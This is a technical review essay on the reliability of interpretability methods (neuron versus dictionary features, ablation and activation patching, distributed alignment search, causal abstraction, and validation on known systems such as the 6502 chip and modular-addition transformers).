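The dictionaries might also divide the same activity differently. Suppose a layer represents objects in ten colours and ten shapes by adding a direction for the colour to a direction for the shape. A dictionary with 20 features, one for each colour and each shape, can rebuild every pattern exactly with two features active. A dictionary with 100 features, one for each combination such as "red square", can do the same with one. Choosing the second dictionary for its sparsity or the first for its small size ignores how the network uses the activity. If later layers respond to red objects whatever their shape, the first dictionary describes the computation better.

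A feature's recurrence is also weak evidence that a network has learned a computation. Features for single words might recur reliably even in a random network, because the words themselves are consistent.

### The argument for going back to neurons

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because they had largely given up on interpreting single neurons. The reason, given in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023), is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If such mixtures come from superposition, a neuron is an arbitrary bundle of features, and researchers have to separate the features before they can study them.

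Cammarata, who helped find the original evidence for this explanation, rejects it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as a way of storing the car feature where later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. When Cammarata retrained the network with the same size and training data but later improvements in architecture, the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

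In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each side a pole. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. According to Cammarata, many apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's original job expands into neighbouring ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

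Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before an auditor ignores it, and on what counts as one thing. This is a serious problem because a person who sees a list of examples can often think of a theme that connects them. If auditors using the same standards also found one main job for 80% of random directions in the layer, the 90% figure would be little evidence about neurons in particular. According to Newsroom America (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

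A neuron's description is better supported if it predicts new activity than if it only fits examples already seen. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions on another Qwen model. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison, since a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from a recipe than from a passage about Utah. Accuracy can also mislead when a neuron rarely fires. If it fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the language model is right 95% of the time about both kinds of passage, fewer than 2% of the passages the model picks out will actually make the neuron fire. In a more demanding test, the researchers used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly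 than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

They also found that the model needs few of its neurons at any moment. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied to zero raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), allowed the same 2.9% rise in error in 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. A person could not follow an explanation with 286,000 parts, even if each neuron had a clear description.

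### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) defend neurons in a different way. These neurons are in a language model's MLP layers, which alternate with layers that move information between words. Each neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Shone and Dunlap therefore examined what a neuron contributes as well as what makes it fire.

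One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the model's output both for a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An auditor who looked only at the inputs would see two unrelated functions, even though the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent related concepts.

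The 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so neither confirms the other. A neuron can respond to many unrelated inputs and still add only one concept. Such a neuron can raise false alarms when used as a detector. An alarm attached to the "John" neuron, for example, would go off for both hackers and Bible readers. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

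### Choosing between descriptions

The same activity can be described exactly in terms of neurons or in terms of other directions, just as a position on a map can be given along north and east or along two diagonal streets. In MLP layers, the neurons' own axes are special because the nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately, and applying it along other axes changes the computation. Suppose the step replaces negative values with zero, so that activity of (3, −1) becomes (3, 0). If the axes are first turned by 45 degrees, the same activity has the coordinates (2.83, 1.41). Both are positive, so the step changes nothing, and turning the axes back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0).

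The residual stream generally lacks such axes. In many models, an engineer could rotate it and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it without changing any output. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accordingly expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but not in the MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, neurons could be the right units in the MLP layers and sparse features the right units in the residual stream.

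Special axes need not match concepts that people recognise, however, and the evidence on this is mixed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, which removes one reason to train the autoencoders. By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image network, principal components gave more complete and easier to understand explanations than neurons did.

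A fairer comparison would give each kind of unit the same number of descriptions of the same length, and test how well they predict activity on new inputs. The choice of inputs also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) proposes using nonsense text, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and random patterns that the model has to learn within a single prompt. A neuron that seems to detect only one topic in ordinary text may respond to something else in these inputs, where a safety researcher most needs the description to be accurate.

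## Changing a network: what ablation and patching show

To test whether a network uses a signal that a probe has found, researchers change the signal and see whether the output changes. These experiments are much cleaner than silencing LIP, but their results have been almost as hard to interpret.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences. In one example, Mary and John go to the store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, components that carry information from one word's position to another. It gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and the difference between the two names' logits is the logarithm of the odds between them. This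 logit difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name.

The team worked backwards from the output with a form of activation patching called path patching:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, which has no right answer, and store the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again, but replace one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution from the altered sentence. The other heads keep their original values.
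3. Measure how far the logit difference falls, and repeat for every head.

Three heads in the later layers caused large drops. These "name movers" attend mostly to the right name and copy whatever name they attend to. The team then repeated the procedure one stage earlier to find the heads that influence where the name movers attend. Four heads make the name movers attend less to the repeated name, using the output of other heads that detect the repetition. The proposed algorithm is to find the names, discount the one that occurs twice and copy the other. The full circuit has 26 heads, including two that lower the right name's score.

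To test the circuit as a whole, the team mean-ablated all the other heads, replacing each head's output with its average over many altered sentences built on the same template. This removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps what all the sentences share, such as that a name comes next. The circuit alone produced a logit difference of 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model. Its faithfulness, or how well it reproduces the full model's output, was therefore 87%. The team left every MLP layer intact, so this result is evidence about their choice of heads and not about a complete mechanism.

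The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model discounts a repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23%, while adding another mention of John instead gave 0.4%. This is good evidence for the algorithm, but weaker evidence that these heads carry it out. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

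### When other components compensate

When the team ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads copied the name instead, and the team called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not depend too much on any of them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that attention layers compensate for one another even in language models trained without dropout.

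Because of this self-repair, ablating an important component can make it look unimportant. Self-repair also exposes a weakness in faithfulness scores. If a model contains two identical circuits and either one is enough, a description of just one is perfectly faithful but leaves out half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares the results. Removing random sets of heads produced small differences, but a search for bad cases found sets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's score was about as faithful as the full circuit, so faithfulness alone would not have shown that these heads were missing.

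*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how poorly single ablations reveal backup heads. When the researchers ablated heads one at a time in the intact model, a backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head only 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. When they removed the name movers first, this rose to 94%. Part of the improvement was almost guaranteed, because the eight backup heads were labeled as such based on their effect after the name movers were removed.

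Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a backup switching on is a component following the same rule as always:

contribution = c + γλ

Here c and γ are constants, and λ is the strength of the signal from the ablated component, from 1 in the intact model to 0 when the signal is gone. Suppose c is 2 and γ is −2. The head contributes nothing in the intact model and 2 after the ablation, so it looks like a dormant backup. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish this rule from a switch, but a test with the signal at half strength can. At that strength, the rule predicts a contribution of 1, while a switch would give 0 or 2.

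The team tested this in four language models that judged whether statements were true. They fitted lines to the contributions at three signal strengths, then used the lines to predict the contributions at two strengths in between. Depending on the model, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation. Of the 81 downstream components, 68 reliably followed the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. In the indirect-object circuit, the rule held for seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach, and all seven opposed the signal. Ahmad and colleagues note that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. The results are therefore better evidence against an abrupt switch than for this exact rule.

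A head can compensate for a fading signal by subtracting less or by adding more. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both in the language model Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one at a time, the backup heads' response grew, and heads that suppress copying gradually stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backup heads' response, so the change that drives it probably reaches them indirectly.

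Self-repair partly resembles the recovery of monkeys whose bias faded while LIP remained silent. The monkeys took a few hundred trials, which gave them time to learn. A network compensates within a single forward pass (one run of calculations from input to output), without any change to its weights. Jeurissen and colleagues could catch the effect of silencing LIP early, but a researcher cannot do the same in a network, because compensation is as strong on the first sentence after an ablation as on the thousandth. A researcher can, however, stop the later heads from responding by holding them at their values from the intact run, which nobody can do in a monkey. A closer parallel is the rat experiment in which silencing parietal cortex on one side had a clear effect only after the frontal area was also silent.

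### How the ablation method changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured the faithfulness of the same indirect-object circuit in several reasonable ways. They ablated either whole heads or individual connections, replaced activations with either an average or the activation from a single altered sentence, and did so either at every word position or only at those specified in the circuit's description. The scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. A score below 0% means the circuit gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, and a score above 100% means it favors the right name more strongly than the full model does.

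The version that best matched the original hypothesis ablated individual connections at the specified positions, and its median score was well over 100%. The excluded connections must therefore, on balance, have pushed the model away from the right answer. An explanation of the model's actual output would have to include them.

Some of these choices have no correct setting, because the ablation helps define the task. Setting activations to zero also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit that passes this test has to supply that information itself. Mean ablation supplies it for the circuit. Miller and colleagues show this problem in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, where one connection carries only the positions of the words. The connection is necessary under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but seems irrelevant when activations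 are copied from another input, because the positions are the same in every input.

The 87% is also a ratio of averages, so it doesn't show how much the circuit's performance varies between sentences. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.56 on every sentence. A circuit that produces 3.10 every time scores 87%, but so does one that produces 6.70 on half the sentences and −0.50 on the rest, although it chooses the wrong name half the time. In the real circuit, Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores for individual sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit also scored consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

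The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after calculating percentages. If the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 6.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4.5 and 1.0, averaging first gives 2.75 out of 3.25, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues obtained substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first. As with averaged firing rates in LIP, the average may describe few of the individual cases.

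### Patching a single direction

A head or layer may carry several kinds of information at once, so researchers often patch only one direction in its activity. If b is the activity in the current run, a is the activity in the run they copy from, and v is a direction of length 1, then

patched activity = b + (a·v − b·v) v

where a·v measures how far a extends along v. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds v by training. It adjusts the direction until the patch produces the desired output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can pass this test even though the network does not normally use it.

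Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit, h₁, tracks the input but has no connection to the output, while the second, h₂, has a connection but is always 0. Only the third, h₃, passes the signal on. If a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in activity from x = 5 along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched h₃. The difference in h₁ determines the size of the patch, and the patch changes h₂, which then affects the output through a connection that carries no signal on any ordinary input.

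Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for the signal for which name comes first, in the eighth layer's MLP activations and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A score of 100% would mean the patch erased the preference, and a higher score would mean it reversed the preference.

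| What they patched | MLP activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activity | −8% | 123.6% |

All three patches had similar effects in the residual stream, where the team counted the part of the direction that the name movers cannot read as disconnected. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot reach the output, and patching all the activity slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. The team even found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

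The developers of DAS replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They think such directions reflect how networks distribute information and are not illusions. To show that the test is faulty, they applied it to h₃, the genuine route in the three-unit network. Without its disconnected part, the direction gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seemed to reject the right answer.

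This result depends on leaving the direction's length below 1 after removing part of it. Restoring the length to 1, as the patching formula requires, brings the output back to 5. But the same happens with the misleading direction, because only one direction in this small network affects the output, so the example cannot show whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues have a better objection to the GPT-2 result. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that if the right name's probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the patch would count as removing about half of the preference, even though the answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to this signal, and that three with effects of this size would together change the answer.

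The two groups agree on more than the dispute suggests. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, a direction in the residual stream changed the answer in 70% of cases, while one in the MLP did so in only 4%. Both results place the name-position signal in the residual stream, and neither gives a reason to think the MLP normally carries it.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a route a hidden pathway if it is inactive on natural inputs of a given kind but affects behaviour under an intervention. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in pretrained language models, where they stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt. In a task about gender, when the planted pathways were visible in individual units, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came mainly through them. Training a direction to change the output therefore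 tends to find hidden pathways where they exist. The experiment does not show how common they are in unaltered models.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching everything. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole if other parts have the opposite effect. In the three-unit network the sum is exact. Patching all the activity raises the output by 4. The misleading direction and h₃ each contribute +4, and the remaining direction, which raises h₁ and lowers h₂, contributes −4. By the same reasoning, if patching one direction in GPT-2's MLP removes 46.7% of the preference and patching the whole MLP increases it by 8%, the rest must increase it by roughly 55%.

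DAS usually trains with an objective that keeps rewarding larger effects, so it favours directions whose effects the rest of the state would normally cancel. Tanyel and Ayvaz had Qwen2.5-0.5B judge film reviews. They patched one learned direction in the last state before the output, and this changed the answer three times as much as replacing the whole input. When they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input instead of exceeding it, DAS came close to that effect in fourteen models. They recommend comparing the effect of every learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state. This check would expose the MLP direction in GPT-2, but it would miss the misleading direction in the three-unit network, because patching that direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state.

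### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a general framework for these tests. A researcher proposes an algorithm and matches each of its variables to a part of the network's activity. The researcher then replaces a variable and its matching activity with their values from another input, and checks whether the algorithm and the network still give the same answer. For example, a network might receive four objects and have to answer "yes" if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does. The proposed algorithm computes one variable for each pair, which records whether the pair matches, and then compares the two variables. Given AABB, both pairs match and the answer is "yes". Given CDEE, the first pair does not match. If the researcher copies the first variable from the CDEE run into the AABB run, the algorithm's answer changes to "no". If the network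 implements this algorithm, copying the matching activity should change its answer to "no" as well.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the causal model agree. The model's variables may not correspond to individual units in the network, so researchers first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that redescribes the network's activity in new coordinates. They make the swap in those coordinates and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search (DAS) allows only rotations and similar linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

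Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task perfectly matches every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
- Every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output.
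- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The result occurs because a complex enough map can work like a codebook if every input produces its own pattern in a layer. The map can pair each pattern with the values that the algorithm's variables would have for that input. It can also pair each swapped combination of values with a pattern that makes the rest of the network produce the algorithm's answer. A perfect match then exists, but the map may be doing the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

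The experiments show that researchers can find such maps in practice. In a small network trained on the task with two pairs, rotations matched the algorithm well in the first two layers but much less well in the third. A flexible map, itself a neural network, matched it almost perfectly in all three, removing the apparent difference between layers. Even when the network had random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

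Sutter and colleagues then tried the indirect-object task on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm had a single variable for the order of the names. With a flexible enough map, it matched models of every size almost perfectly, even before training, and it matched the two smallest even though they never learned the task. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task. When the map was limited to rotations, the accuracy of the match in the largest model rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance on the task.

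The theorem resembles Jones and Dzhafarov's proof that models of choice and reaction time can fit any data if their distributions are unrestricted. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) relates it to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on naive accounts of implementation, the claim that a system implements a computation becomes trivial. Philosophers had expected causal requirements to solve this problem, but the theorem shows that these requirements are not enough if the map is unrestricted. The paper answers that explanations need not allow unrestricted maps, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn some of the maps the theorem relies on.

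The obvious remedy is to restrict the map to linear functions, which Sutter and colleagues recommend when there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant information linearly. The swaps then test that assumption together with the algorithm. A linear match may also not be unique, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that different algorithms can fit the same network. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports spurious matches even with linear maps that rotate the activity and then linearly transform only two of its coordinates.

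Another safeguard is to test the map on inputs that differ from those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy on the indirect-object task was low, apparently because it had learned something specific to the training names. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on new sentences with familiar names, so testing on those had not revealed the problem.

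## Systems whose workings are known: do the methods find them?

There is no independent record of how LIP or GPT-2 works, so two groups that disagree about a mechanism can't look up which of them is right. They can, however, try their methods on a system they already understand. Latimer's simulated spike trains and the random networks in the probing studies, which contain no learned computation to find, were both checks of this kind. Other researchers have run broader tests, on systems from a computer chip to small networks that do arithmetic.

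### A microprocessor studied like a brain

The MOS 6502 microprocessor ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran an early Atari games console. A team of enthusiasts photographed the chip and reconstructed the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough that a simulation could run the original games. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, treated this simulation as a brain. They counted starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its behaviours, and a transistor switching on as a spike.

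Engineers know how the chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes the numbers in its registers (small stores inside the chip), often using a unit that adds and subtracts. Jonas and Kording asked whether standard methods from neuroscience would produce anything like this description.

Jonas and Kording removed transistors from a simulated microprocessor one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. That leaves at most 385 that mattered to some games but not to others. A few stopped only one game. Each transistor does a small part of a simple operation such as addition, but a researcher who knew nothing about chips might report finding a "Donkey Kong transistor". If Donkey Kong were the only game that added large numbers while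 starting up, a transistor that carries the highest digit would seem specific to it.

Recordings were just as easy to misread. Some transistors switched on at rates that varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another, correctly linked the decoder to the chip's status bits. But it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it failed to detect that the accumulator, which holds results, influences the other registers. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals, much as LIP researchers look for a few directions in population activity. Some of these signals followed the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. These are real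 parts of the chip's operation, but they don't explain how it carries out instructions.

Most of these measurements were accurate. The games failed without certain transistors, and some signals tracked the clock. Claims about what a signal represents and what a part causes can therefore both be true while the algorithm remains unknown.

The study is weaker evidence against research that starts from a hypothesis. LIP researchers had a proposed algorithm and a task designed to isolate it, whereas each game uses many of the chip's operations at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also think someone who guessed the chip's structure correctly could test the guess fairly easily.

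### An integrator that isn't there

A hypothesis does not help if the method would confirm it whether or not it was true. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in a common way of studying how neurons hold a running total. Researchers record some of a circuit's neurons, fit a simpler model to the recordings, and analyse the model as a stand-in for the circuit.

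The team simulated two kinds of circuit that can integrate. In both, a neuron's activity fades with a time constant τ (say, 0.1 seconds) unless something replaces it.

In a line attractor, a pattern of activity feeds back on itself. If the feedback replaces a fraction λ of what leaks away, then

time constant of the pattern = τ / (1 − λ)

With λ at 0.99, the pattern lasts for about 10 seconds. With λ at exactly 1, it never fades, and each new piece of evidence moves the activity to another resting point along a line. The tuning has to be precise, because at 0.95 the pattern lasts only about 2 seconds.

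In a feedforward chain, each stage passes its activity to the next, and no pattern sustains itself. In the simplest chain, each stage gains exactly what the previous stage loses, so the activity summed over all stages stays constant until it leaves the last one. If each stage holds activity for about 0.1 seconds, a chain of 100 stages can hold the total for roughly 10 seconds. A stage may be a pattern spread over many neurons, so a researcher looking at individual neurons won't necessarily see a chain.

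Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each simulated circuit and fitted a standard model with five hidden variables. The model matched the recordings from both circuits very well. In both cases, its longest time constant was more than 64 times as long as the next longest, and earlier researchers had taken a ratio of 2 as a sign of a line attractor. By that standard, the method correctly identified the line attractor, but it also identified one in the chain, where no pattern of activity sustains itself for longer than τ.

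The model makes this error because it has only five variables. A chain of five stages lasts about half a second, so five variables can hold a total for 10 seconds only if one of them sustains itself. The model therefore has to use feedback whether or not the circuit does. A good fit can't reveal the mistake, so finding a line attractor this way is little evidence that the circuit has one. The model that Luo and colleagues fitted to recordings from rats had two hidden variables, so it could not have revealed a long chain either. Their test of whether later clicks still affected the choice doesn't depend on the model's ability to detect a chain.

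*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports a similar error in a simulated zebrafish, and a way to correct it. In the true circuit, one population of neurons depends on input from another. A model fitted without wiring data largely missed this input and relied on spurious feedback within the receiving population. The researchers then gave another model a list of which connections exist between the two populations, but not their strengths. This model recovered which connections excite and which inhibit, and the pattern of their strengths. After a large disturbance, it also settled much as the true circuit did, while the first model produced false oscillations.

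The wiring list helped because it ruled out explanations that the recordings could not. McCormick (2026) argues more generally in *Position* that many incompatible mechanisms produce essentially the same relationships in observational data, and that researchers should prioritize identifying structure over building more complex models. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tested models trained on the current and voltage of a simulated neuron with known equations, and concluded that recovering the neuron's hidden states does not prove that a model has the neuron's mechanism.

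### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues tested whether complete knowledge of a network's units and wiring is enough to single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network could compute this as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". Their network was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits that passed the usual tests.

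One search began by finding circuits. The team ran every possible subset of neurons and connections on its own and kept the 85 that still gave all the right answers. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons feeding into it. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

The other search began with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. It used interchange intervention accuracy, the swapping test from causal abstraction. Both algorithms got perfect scores, and the search found 159 ways to match them to the network.

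Researchers can interpret the same neuron in more than one way. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who counts it as "on" above 0.5 will read it as OR, and one who counts it as "on" only above 1.5 will read it as AND. If the other neurons already determine the network's output, both readings can be consistent with that output.

The totals probably overstate how much the explanations differ. If ten connections had no effect on the answers, leaving each one in or out would produce 1,024 circuits with the same working parts. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so there are few chances to show that an explanation is wrong. The perfect scores of two different algorithms are more worrying, because they don't depend on how the circuits are counted.

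Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. This gives some hope for language models, which use the same units for many tasks. But in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the team found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

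Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. If someone only wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that allows this may be good enough. They compare this to classical mechanics, where two formulations describe different underlying quantities but predict the same results. If uniqueness does matter, they doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would secure it, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject another explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation either to cover all of the network's internal states and justify leaving any component out, or to pass several kinds of test. Accepting any explanation that allows prediction and control is reasonable as long as the competing explanations agree about the cases that matter, but explanations that agree on every tested input can still disagree about a new one.

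Biological constraints may leave a brain with fewer possible solutions than an unconstrained network has. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, point out that firing rates can't be negative and that spikes and strong connections use energy. They argue that these constraints exclude many arrangements, so the activity of single neurons can reveal the algorithm. One of their examples is an XOR task with a third input that also separates the two answers, by an adjustable gap. When the gap is large, the network uses the third input directly and needs two neurons. When it is small, the network doesn't use the third input and needs four neurons, one for each combination of the other two. They show that the difference in energy use between the solutions can explain the switch, and that the neurons' activity reveals which solution the network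 has learned. But researchers already knew both solutions in this example, and Whittington and Dorrell acknowledge that their thesis is far from proven.

### Adding on a clock face

Mathematicians fully understand modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, and researchers can test a trained network on every possible input. But researchers still have to discover which procedure the network uses.

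On a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 7 = 3. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reported that a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, adds in this way. Their account is known through Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, as the clock algorithm. The network stores each number as a point on a circle, using the cosine and sine of its angle. It then combines the two points with the standard formulas

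cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 8 and 7, the cosines are −0.50 and −0.87 and the sines are −0.87 and −0.50. The formulas give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, which is the point at 90 degrees. The network then scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and this point. The right answer, 3, scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and the opposite hour, 9, scores −1.

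The right answer's score of 1 is only slightly higher than its neighbours' 0.87, so networks use several circles with the numbers in different orders. On a second circle, each hour could be 150 degrees from the next. The neighbours, 2 and 4, would then score −0.87 on that circle and each total 0 over both. The right answer would total 2, and the best wrong answer would total 1.

The clock algorithm has to multiply the two inputs' coordinates, which a transformer can do with attention. Zhong and colleagues trained a network with fixed attention and found that it used a different procedure. They called this the pizza algorithm because it works inside the circle instead of on its edge.

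The pizza algorithm averages the two points. For 8 and 7, the average is (−0.68, −0.68), which lies at 225 degrees. For 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, it lies at 45 degrees, on the opposite side of the centre. All pairs that add up to 3 have their averages on this one line through the centre, so each answer has its own pair of opposite slices. To find the slice, the network only needs sums and absolute values. Writing x and y for the coordinates of the average, one version calculates

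α = |x| − |y|

β = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

For 8 and 7, α is 0 and β is 0.97. This again gives a point at 90 degrees, although the network has not multiplied anything.

The algorithm has a weakness because the averages lie at different distances from the centre. The table shows the score of the right answer on a single circle.

| Sum | Answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
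| 4 + 11 | 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 0 + 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The average of two opposite hours is the centre itself, so a single pizza circle can't distinguish 0 + 6 from 1 + 7.

### Telling the clock from the pizza

Both algorithms give the right answers if a network has enough circles, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues instead tested for the weakness by training networks to add modulo 59 and measuring how much the right answer's score depended on the distance between the two inputs. On a scale where 0 means distance explains everything and 1 means it explains nothing, the result was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention.

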